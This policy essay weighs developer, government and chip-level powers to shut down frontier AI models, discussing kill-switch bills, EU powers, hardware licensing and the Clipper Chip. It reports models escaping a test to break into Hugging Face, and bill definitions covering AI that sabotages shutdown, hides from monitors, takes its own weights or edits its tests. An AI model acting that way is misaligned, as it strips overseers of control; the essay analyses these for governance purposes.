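The incident is better evidence for giving developers more sources of warning, and for requiring them to watch their own tests, than for giving the power to somebody else. A government agency would have had no logs from an unreleased model, and a court would have had no case before it. Hugging Face noticed because it was under attack. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representative Ted Lieu nevertheless cited the incident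 in presenting the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power.

### Revenue and competition

Even a developer that sees the danger must act against its own interest to withdraw a model. O'Brien and colleagues list the financial, reputational and legal harms of withdrawal, and add that a company that withdraws a model early may lose its position to a competitor that does not.

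Under the decision rule from the first section, if a missed revocation does 99 times as much harm as a wrongful one, the capability should be revoked once the danger is 1 percent likely. A developer that bears all the harm from a wrongful revocation but only a tenth of the harm from a missed one faces a ratio of 9.9 to 1, so it will wait until the danger is about 9 percent likely, even if everyone in the company is honest.

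Competition makes developers wait longer before withdrawing a model. Customers who leave for a rival may not come back, which raises the cost of withdrawing. And if the rival's model is just as dangerous, withdrawal prevents less harm. The gap between rivals can be small. In a simulated cyberattack run by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and an early version of Mythos in three. Each developer could truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change little, so all the models would stay available.

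Both companies' rules allow for this reasoning. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and remains more protective than the competitor. Anthropic requires the approval of its board and Trust. These conditions should keep a company from using the argument casually, but they don't help when the argument is correct for each company and leaves them all worse off if they all act on it.

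Self-interest can also affect the evidence. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's own explanation that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, since the declaration would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause. Similarly, if finding a danger means revoking a product, a company has a reason to look less hard, and outsiders without the logs will find it difficult to tell. The developer's access to evidence that outsiders lack is the best argument for giving it the power, but it also makes misuse of that power hard to detect.

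There is less direct evidence that money has weakened a safety decision. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and The Next Web linked the move to a possible stock market listing. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), so the report is weak evidence.

Anthropic responds to the worry about competition by arguing that a careful company that stops alone may make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the company would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real and prefer an open admission to a promise the company would not keep. They also think Anthropic could have committed to more, such as requiring board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

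But the reply does not support leaving the power with developers alone. If each company is right to keep going because the others will, only someone with authority over all of them can change the outcome. Anthropic reaches much the same conclusion in its policy, writing that it is probably best for third parties to judge whether each developer's safety case is adequate.

### When a state depends on the supplier

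Governments have the opposite fear, that a developer will be too ready to switch a model off. If an army plans its operations with a hosted model, the supplier can interrupt them over a safety concern, a contract dispute or a political disagreement. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made this a practical concern.

*Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, quotes a US national-security memorandum on this fear. The memorandum holds that no company should be able to "disable or degrade" an AI system that soldiers depend on, or to modify it materially without the federal government's knowledge and approval. This principle is easy to defend during a battle, when losing the system for even a few minutes could lead to deaths and the supplier may know nothing about the operation it is interrupting.

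However, the wording covers much more than shutdown. Read literally, it would count a classifier like the one Anthropic added to Fable as a material modification, because the classifier changes what the model will do. A developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in a military model would then need permission before making even a mild repair. For these systems, the government has in effect taken over the decision and left the developer to detect and fix the problem.

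Developers can address part of the worry by planning ahead. O'Brien and colleagues advise them to list possible restrictions in their contracts, so that customers know in advance what may happen, and to agree on fallback systems for critical users. A contract could also require notice before any change that isn't urgent. Krikorian, whose company is a customer of Anthropic's and not a frontier developer, replies that in June the government itself disabled a system that millions of people relied on, by a single decision made in one evening on verbal evidence. On this view, a state that objects to a supplier having such power should be wary of holding it without rules.

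A developer could also remove the worry entirely by installing the model on servers that the military runs and giving up any means of cutting off access. But the developer would then no longer see the logs or control the machines, and would lose most of what made it well suited to hold the power.

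## The case for a government agency that can order a shutdown

A developer deciding whether to withdraw its own model weighs lost revenue against harm that will mostly fall on other people. If the model helps someone shut down a city's water system, the residents may never have used the model or agreed to the risk. They cannot protect themselves by switching to another product, and a lawsuit comes too late to prevent the harm. A government can act on their behalf before the harm occurs, and they can vote it out if it acts badly.

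The argument also rests on the old principle that nobody should judge their own case. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined consumer and AI-safety organizations in urging the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal based on the handling of nuclear materials and pathogens, contrasts AI development with weapons manufacturing, where the Pentagon stations its own staff inside contractors' plants while the work is under way. AI developers police themselves, and outside researchers usually arrive after something has gone wrong.

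Unlike a single company, an agency can also order all developers to withdraw a dangerous function on the same day, so no domestic competitor gains an advantage.

These arguments give more reason to distrust the developer than to trust the agency. Officials have their own bias, toward revoking, and the June order rested on a finding that Anthropic and outside security experts considered minor. The case for giving an agency this power therefore depends a good deal on the conditions a law would attach to it.

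### Companies covered by the AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. It would give the power to order a shutdown to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

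The July 13 draft of the U.S. House bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at market cloud prices. A company is covered only if it runs the system, or something that incorporates it, and offers it to others through a hosted service or a similar connection. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

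The revenue test exempts small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new laboratory could train a model as capable as Mythos, sell it to a handful of customers and stay below the revenue threshold. The phrase "such technology" is also ambiguous. The sponsors presumably meant large AI systems in general, in which case the bill covers every leading developer. If the phrase means one particular system, the bill would exempt every new model until at least the year after its release, because the model would have earned nothing the year before.

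The Secretary could fix such problems by rule. The bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, considering the burden on small businesses, the system's potential in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and how its weights are made available. That flexibility is useful in a fast-moving field, but it lets the Secretary change one of the main limits on the Secretary's own power.

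The bill appears not to cover a developer that only publishes open weights and doesn't host the model. It could cover a cloud company that hosts the same model and earns enough from it, but that company could stop only the copies on its own servers.

Before any emergency, covered companies would have to maintain the technical means to halt a model, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is good evidence that voters want companies to be able to stop their systems, but not that voters want Homeland Security to decide when.

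### An incident that "has occurred"

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. A covered incident is any of four kinds of event, provided it happened outside red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws) and "other structured testing".

1. Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it.
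2. Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. Concealment by the system of a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining access to its own weights.

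Only the second ground for an order requires anyone to suffer harm. A model that hides its actions from a monitor could justify an order even if it has done no damage. This is sensible because such behavior is a warning of worse to come. The definition of loss of control is so broad that it might even cover a coding agent that edits the tests it was supposed to pass.

Under the bill, the response to human misuse is much slower. If criminals persuade a model to write ransomware, the model is following its user's instructions and is neither resisting shutdown nor hiding anything. Unless "loss of control" is stretched to cover any goal the developer would disapprove of, the Secretary must wait for ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

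The bill includes a forward-looking test in the part on capabilities that companies must maintain, which refers to measures that apply when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. The part on emergency orders does not use those words. Nevertheless, in a statement published by Congressman Ted Lieu's office, ARI president Brad Carson praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

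The stricter wording has some merit because an agency can document an event that has already happened and others can check the documents, whereas an official can exaggerate the risk of a future one. But even a small probability of harm can justify acting when failing to revoke a capability would do far more damage than revoking it wrongly, and this bill makes the Secretary wait for the first incident however likely it is. A better version might let the Secretary order mild measures on evidence of a credible risk, but require an incident or an imminent threat for a full shutdown.

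### Whether the bill would have applied in June and July

Lieu's office cites the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the break-in at Hugging Face as the reasons for the bill. It says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in the first case, and claims that the bill addresses the problems both events caused.

On the public evidence, the Secretary could not have used the bill against Fable. Amazon's researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, but nobody reported an attack, a death or any damage. The model was doing what its users asked, so it was not pursuing a goal of its own. Getting around a safeguard is also different from the system changing its own safety restrictions. The researchers' probing may well count as structured testing. Lieu's office describes the bill as covering models with "insufficient guardrails", but the bill does not treat weak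 guardrails as a covered incident.

The Hugging Face case is closer, although the models escaped during an internal test. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they compromised Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had instructed them to target, and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that all this happened during structured testing and that the bill therefore excludes it. Homeland Security could reply that the test effectively ended when the models reached another company's computers. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports that reply, because it requires a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" or require a controlled environment for it. Homeland Security's reading seems better, since an exemption for tests should protect experiments that stay inside the laboratory.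 A company facing a shutdown would still contest it.

The agency would also have to treat breaking into Hugging Face as an unintended goal in its own right, because the models were trying to complete tasks that OpenAI had set them. OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research model it had never released. If "such technology" means the particular system, the bill did not apply to that model, because OpenAI was not offering it to anyone.

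Congress could fix most of this with a few words defining where a test ends and explicitly covering unreleased models. As written, though, the bill clearly covers neither of the events its sponsors cite, and the Commerce Department would probably still have needed its export law in June.

### The order, the report to Congress and the fines

Once an incident has occurred, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but the bill does not require their agreement. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This matters because the definition of loss of control is so wide. If a coding agent cheats on its tests, the Secretary might reasonably tell the company to disable one feature, but not to take the model away from millions of people.

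The company must carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order may affect them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. Homeland Security then checks that it has, through an audit, remote data or an on-site inspection. The company may ask for reconsideration and go to court, but asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order.

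The Secretary must also report to Congress on the finding behind the order, each action it required and the company it applied to. In June, four House members had to write to the Commerce Department to ask who would decide on the models' return and by what criteria. The report would give Congress at least some of the reasons for an order without members having to ask. But the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require the Secretary to publish it. It also exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws.

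A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Other violations carry fines of up to $2 million a day. The higher fine would far exceed the revenue of a company that barely meets the revenue test, because $500 million a year is less than $1.4 million a day. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its models takes in more than $20 million a day, so it could lose more revenue by shutting them all down than by paying the fine. For a very large developer, the more effective threat may be a court order, which the Secretary can ask the Attorney General to seek.

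The bill has not become law. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California's plan for imminent threats

Under the approach in California's November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, state officials could order an immediate shutdown before a system causes harm, if the threat is imminent and the developer cannot or will not contain it. The developer therefore gets the first chance to act. This is sensible because the developer usually knows the least damaging repair, and the state can step in if the developer fails or refuses to make it.

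The report calls for containment at several levels. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), developers would need verified plans for containing risks and shutting their models down. Independent testing would continue throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a story from the news service CalMatters, adds that the report would cut the deadline for companies to disclose a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. The federal bill would allow 15 days.

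However, the report names no official who would decide. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with four outside experts and consulted the Office of Emergency Services, but none of them automatically gets the power. This is a serious omission in an emergency plan, because a company may receive conflicting instructions and every official has an excuse to wait for someone else. The federal bill at least identifies a Secretary whom Congress can summon.

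It is also unclear how much evidence would be needed to show that a threat is imminent. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for corporate risk managers, makes this complaint about California's plan and about the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan federal proposal whose sponsors released an outline on November 19. The outline would allow the government to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Frazier's essay with Lisa Klaassen, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), finds the same confusion in kill-switch proposals generally, over who gives the order, what it shuts off and when it is justified. A law can't list every danger in advance, but it could give examples, such as a working attack on a power grid that the model reproduces on request.

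California's plan is still a set of recommendations. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". A separate proposed initiative, which the state's Legislative Analyst's Office has reviewed, would create a commission that could issue emergency orders to prevent imminent catastrophic harm.

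Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening and perhaps a moral duty to protect their citizens. But a state's order might affect people elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, and if California ordered either company to shut down a model entirely, it would cut off users in Ohio and Japan, who can't vote in California.

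### What the European Commission can already do

European Union law already includes a comparable power. Under the AI Act, the European Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models and may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum would be $900 million, equal to 45 days of the American bill's highest daily fine.

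The Commission can act before a disaster happens. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to a concrete risk, and the Commission can then require access to the model and evaluate it or appoint experts to do so. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the European Union on a large scale, the Commission may request measures to reduce it. Before the Commission does so, its AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the company, and the Commission can make any promises the company offers legally binding.

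This procedure suits a case like Fable better than the American bill does. The Commission could have acted on a jailbreak before anyone used it in an attack, and the dialogue could have led to the new classifier that ended the dispute. But the Act is loosely drafted on withdrawals and recalls, where precision matters most. It allows them simply where "necessary and appropriate", although it requires a "serious and substantiated concern" for requests for risk-reducing measures. A general duty of proportionality in European law narrows this discretion somewhat.

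Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers became available on August 2, 2026. They apply only in the European market, so a company could withdraw a model there and keep selling it elsewhere.

### Amodei's proposal to block dangerous training

Support for a government veto also comes from inside the industry. Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the November essay that announced Anthropic's training delay. The legislation would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company, and it would let the government block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

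Strikingly, this proposal comes from the head of Anthropic, two of whose models the government forced offline in June. The company has an interest in rules that also slow its competitors, but its proposal can still be right, and it addresses the difficulty each developer has in stopping alone.

Blocking a training run stops a dangerous model before any business or hospital depends on it, so a mistaken order to block training does less harm than a mistaken revocation. But the power to block training doesn't help when a model's dangers are discovered after it is in use. A government would need both powers, and evidence strong enough to delay training might be too weak to justify taking a working system away from its users. Amodei has only outlined his plan in an essay, and it has not become law.

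### Federal review before release

The federal government began setting up its own review of frontier models in 2026, but that system gives it no power to withdraw one. President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on June 2, a week before Fable's release. It directs the head of the NSA to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

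All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it authorizes no mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. If officials conclude that a released model is dangerous, they can ask the developer to withdraw it or look for another law to use, as the Commerce Department did ten days after Trump signed the order.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow or the review is too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems may attract attackers.

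The administration finished the detailed framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House had still not released it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who could see it, and called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. That description contradicts the order's wording, but it may be right in practice, since a developer that remembers what happened in June may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

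*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three unnamed people, that the framework exempts open-weight models. Nobody can recall a model's weights after they are released, so review before release matters most for these models, even though the usual reason for exempting them is that they are less capable than the best hosted ones.

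Congress may make the system compulsory. A Senate draft in September would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Review before release could help with later revocations because officials who have tested a model know what it can do and which safeguards it relies on. But it would not prevent disagreement, since the government had helped test Fable's safeguards and was still demanding its withdrawal three days after release.

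### Whether the government has the expertise

A common objection is that these agencies have too few people who understand frontier models. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the executive order's technical work would need or which organizations should do it. The order relied on money that agencies already had. The Treasury, which is to lead a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, had not specifically requested funding for it in the 2027 budget. The AI Kill Switch Act tasks CISA with writing rules within 90 days, inspecting companies and judging incidents, but provides no money for this work.

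A shortage of experts would slow an agency down and would likely make its orders broader. Officials who do not understand how a classifier works cannot easily order a change to it, but they can always order the whole model offline. Mistaken orders would therefore do more harm.

Supporters reply that the government already has much of the expertise, spread across several agencies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would combine the knowledge of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies to create a common scale of AI hazards. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It argues that governments "need not build this capacity from scratch" and could start from industry's methods while keeping authority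 over the requirements. Microsoft has a commercial interest in such rules, but its point about existing methods is reasonable.

Events in June give this reply some support. The Commerce Department's AI testing center and the NSA examined Anthropic's first changes to Fable within days and, by one official's account, found them inadequate. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could reach both groups through consultation with Commerce and the intelligence director. The NSA's deputy director has also said the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). But an agency would need specialists in fields other than hacking to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or was hiding its intentions from a monitor.

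Such an agency would probably be easier to fund than to staff. The proposed California commission would charge AI companies registration fees and annual assessments, so its budget would not depend entirely on legislators. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create an Office of AI Security, which could build a permanent staff.

Outside auditors could do part of the work, though they may depend on the companies they examine. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories. In response, California's report recommends that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies.

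The agency also needs only enough expertise to tell strong evidence from weak, not enough to match a developer's engineers, because it can order a result without designing the repair. In a case like Fable, it could give the company three days to block a particular technique or suspend the affected function, then have its own testers check the result. A few dozen specialists might be able to do this for the largest developers, provided the law gave them access to the models and logs before an emergency.

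## The case for a shutdown key held by the government

An agency that orders a shutdown still needs the company to carry it out. In June, the Commerce Department wrote a letter, and Anthropic switched off the models. If the government held its own shutdown key, officials or an agent they appointed could send a signed command or withhold a signed permission, and the machines running the model would stop even if the developer objected.

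One reason for the government to hold a key is that a company might refuse a shutdown order. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a very large developer could lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines for refusing. A company might also be unable to obey because hackers or a disloyal employee had taken over the systems it would use to stop the model. Or the model might be running on machines the company doesn't control, for instance because someone had stolen the weights, and an order to the developer wouldn't stop that copy.

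Refusal is probably the least pressing of these worries. Anthropic thought the June order was wrong but still took Fable offline within five hours. If a model runs in known data centers on a government's own territory, officials can also turn to the cloud company or, as a last resort, send someone to cut the power. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calls direct physical control of data centers the most straightforward way to govern AI, and proposes an off-switch mainly for chips that end up unsupervised. The main advantage of a key is therefore that it could stop hardware that officials cannot find or physically reach.

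### Chips that need a license to run

A key that worked only through the developer's software would add little, because whoever controls the servers could remove the software that checks for it. The serious proposals put the check in the chips. The Center for a New American Security's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes that a security module check each chip's operating license and its firmware (built-in control software). Either the manufacturer or a regulator could issue the licenses. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) suggests that the regulator could renew them while the manufacturer ran the system. A chip with an expired license would stop or slow down.

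These designs are default-off because, as Petrie points out, an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that someone has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

Petrie's version works in five steps.

1. When the chip powers on, its allowance of computation is zero. A small circuit called a security block generates a long random number.
2. The chip sends this number to the license issuer, probably through the chip's owner.
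3. If the issuer approves, it uses its secret key to sign a license that is valid only for that number.
4. The security block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. If the signature is genuine, the block increases the allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls until a new license arrives.

Each request contains a different random number, so the owner cannot reuse an old license. The chip holds no secret, so taking it apart does not reveal how to make licenses. Petrie would put thousands of these blocks on each chip and have each one control some small but necessary operation. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors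 on an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, so that people have time to restore a broken connection before the chips stop. But a chip that has just received a three-day license can run for three more days after officials decide to stop it, whereas a source at Anthropic said the government gave the company 90 minutes in June. Hourly licenses would let officials act much faster, but a network failure of an hour or so would stop every chip.

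A chip license also can't target a particular model. It lets the chip run without identifying what runs on it, so withholding it would stop every other program on the same hardware too. Officials would also have to know which chips were running the dangerous model, and CNAS accepts that its plan requires a way to track chip ownership. Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models or tasks. Until then, someone with only a chip-license key could not cap usage or disable one function. Software can be more precise, though the Salesforce product that Axios describes works only in systems connected to it. It can halt a single request, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials an agent needs.

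Chip licenses could restrict the use of stolen and open-weight models. However, running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Sastry and colleagues concede that controls on data-center chips could not reliably cover the hardware needed to run a few copies of a smaller model. A license system would be much better at preventing a thief from serving a stolen model to millions of people than at preventing a small group from using it in private.

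### The hardware in 2026 and the Chip Security Act

No working prototype of such an off-switch exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates twenty proposed mechanisms and places embedded off-switches and remote disablement in the category "requires R&D", which covers ideas that are technically plausible but not yet built. Some of the components are already on sale. The H100 has cryptographic keys fused into it at the factory and checks that its firmware is genuine when it starts. Intel sells a product that controls access to chip features by license. Ansari compares this to a RAND proposal that would cut a chip to 1 percent of its performance when its license expired.

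CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. Ansari cites another four years for the new chips to spread widely. A full program started now would not cover enough chips until about mid-2032. A firmware update could bring a weaker version to existing chips much sooner, but Petrie, who has also designed one, warns that a skilled attacker with physical access could defeat it at a single point.

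Physical attacks are the main unsolved problem. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the open challenges. As an intermediate step, CNAS proposes chips that would show inspectors if anyone had tampered with them. This would probably deter an American company that expects inspections, but it would not deter a thief, or a foreign government that had seized the chips and did not care what inspectors later found.

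Congress has been considering a much more modest measure, the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447), which would require advanced chips to have a means of verifying their location before they are exported. Legis1 reports that the Commerce Department would have 180 days from enactment to put this into effect. Chipmakers would also have to report possible smuggling, and the department would study further methods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. An earlier text, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted periodic audits in place of a technical check. In the technical check, trusted servers send the chip a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server.

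None of these provisions turns a chip off. Ansari describes a separate proposal for "region locking", which would disable a chip if nobody could verify its location. The technology in the act could therefore become part of an off-switch, but Congress would have to decide on that step separately.

Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act on March 26, 2026, a week after a Super Micro co-founder was indicted on charges of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, said that the act was going into a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defense bill. An amendment that Huizenga (2026) submitted to the House version is more cautious. It would first have the Commerce Department assess which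 mechanisms could reliably detect diverted chips.

### The Clipper Chip

The US government once tried to build its own key into private technology. In 1992, AT&T announced a device that encrypted ordinary telephone calls. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative that the government could decrypt. Matt Blaze, who was then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government persuaded AT&T to switch to the new system by agreeing to buy a large number of the devices, which cost more than $1,000 each.

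The Clinton administration announced the system in April 1993. It was built around the Clipper Chip, a tamper-resistant encryption chip that used a secret NSA algorithm. Companies did not have to use the chip, but they had a strong incentive to. Export law treated encryption as a munition, and officials made clear that they would not license exports of encryption they could not break. Companies could freely export products that contained the chip.

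The system used key escrow, in which a third party holds a key and may use it under stated conditions. Every chip had its own permanent key, and two federal agencies each held half of it, so neither could decrypt anything alone.

Blaze (1994) explained in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* how police would use the two halves of a chip's permanent key. Each conversation had a temporary key. Before the conversation began, the sender's chip transmitted a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF). It contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), the temporary key encrypted with the permanent key (80 bits), and a checksum (16 bits), which is a short number calculated from other data so that a receiver can detect errors or tampering. The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" common to every compatible chip. Police who intercepted a call would use the family key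 to read the serial number and take it to the two agencies. With both halves of the permanent key, they could recover the temporary key and decrypt the call.

To stop people from leaving out the LEAF, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid one. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's permanent key, so it could check only the LEAF's checksum, not whether the temporary key inside was genuine.

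Blaze realized that the LEAF's 16-bit checksum was too short. It has only 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A sender could try random strings on an encryption card until one passed. Each try took about 38 milliseconds on Blaze's equipment, so the average search of 65,536 tries took about 42 minutes. Sixty cards could cut that average to under 45 seconds. The receiving chip would accept the false LEAF and decrypt the message normally, but police would find only random numbers where the serial number and temporary key should have been.

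A 42-minute delay is too long for a telephone call but acceptable for email or stored files. A 32-bit checksum would have lengthened the same search on one card to about five years. The LEAF had no room for the longer checksum, so engineers would have had to redesign much of the system or include less of the temporary key.

NIST (1994), the federal standards institute, replied that key escrow was voluntary and had met its basic objective of giving users secure communications while still allowing lawful wiretaps. The flaw did not expose anyone's messages, as Blaze had written. But the reply did not address the problem that anyone who sent a false LEAF could have secure communications and escape the wiretap.

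Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw, because a growing database of keys would have attracted thieves, and because the system required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. Critics had also asked from the start why criminals would choose encryption that the government had announced it could read. Only AT&T ever made a full product with the system, and by 2000 the government had relaxed its export rules and given up on key escrow.

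The disaster officials had predicted did not happen. According to official figures for 2010, police encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and still obtained the evidence in all six. Investigators had found ways around encryption, often through the computers at either end of a conversation. Officials who want to stop a hosted model also have alternatives to a shutdown key, such as ordering the cloud company to stop running it.

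### Why cryptographers opposed key escrow

The most influential criticism applied to every system of this kind, not just Clipper. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), written by eleven specialists including Blaze, argued that guaranteed government access always requires a secret that is extremely sensitive and constantly available. Greed, ideology or blackmail might lead an insider to misuse it. Collecting many people's keys in one place also makes an attack more worthwhile, since a single theft could expose all of a company's data.

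They were equally worried about the people and procedures around the key. More than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies might request access, and federal rules called for an answer within two hours, day or night. In that time, staff would have to verify the officer, the court order and the target. Someone who stole an officer's signing key could forge requests for other keys. Splitting a key between two agents, as Clipper did, would reduce some of these risks, but it would at least double the agents' costs, and someone would still have to reassemble the key quickly.

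Many of the same people returned to the subject, with more evidence, after the FBI's director and Britain's prime minister called for guaranteed access to encrypted data. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) describes how unknown intruders listened to the telephones of 100 senior members of the Greek government for ten months in 2004 and 2005. The case is particularly strong evidence because the intruders got in through a feature that Vodafone's equipment provided for lawful wiretaps. When the NSA tested telephone switches with such features, it found security problems in every one.

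The 2015 paper adds that security engineers would normally keep such a valuable key offline or split it among several people, but that the demand for rapid access makes both precautions impractical. It also asks why French or German organizations would use a system that gave the US government access to their data when they could use a local one that did not.

### Secrecy and availability

A thief with Clipper's escrowed keys could have read other people's conversations, including old recordings, without their knowledge. A stolen shutdown key could be used to stop a model but not to read messages, and everyone would notice when the model stopped. That visibility also makes abuse by officials easier to detect, though not necessarily easier to prevent.

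An outage can still do permanent harm, for example if an ambulance service relies on the model. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, could use a disabling mechanism to attack computing infrastructure and endanger lives.

What an attacker could do depends on whether the key signs stop orders or licenses.

| Failure | Key that signs stop orders (default-on) | Key that signs licenses (default-off) |
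|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the key | The thief can shut models down | The thief can keep chips running against the government's wishes |
| Someone destroys every copy | Officials can no longer stop anything | All the chips stop for good when their allowance runs out |
| The network fails | The order does not arrive | The chips stop until someone delivers new licenses |

The theft of a license key would therefore have much the same effect as Blaze's false LEAF. People would go on using the system, but the government would lose control over them. Petrie proposes storing the key in hardware security modules, requiring several parties to approve its use, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Petrie also wants backups in several places in case someone destroys the original, although each backup is another copy to guard. Recovering from a theft would be difficult because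 the design builds the matching public key permanently into each chip. This prevents tampering, but also stops anyone from replacing the key on chips already sold.

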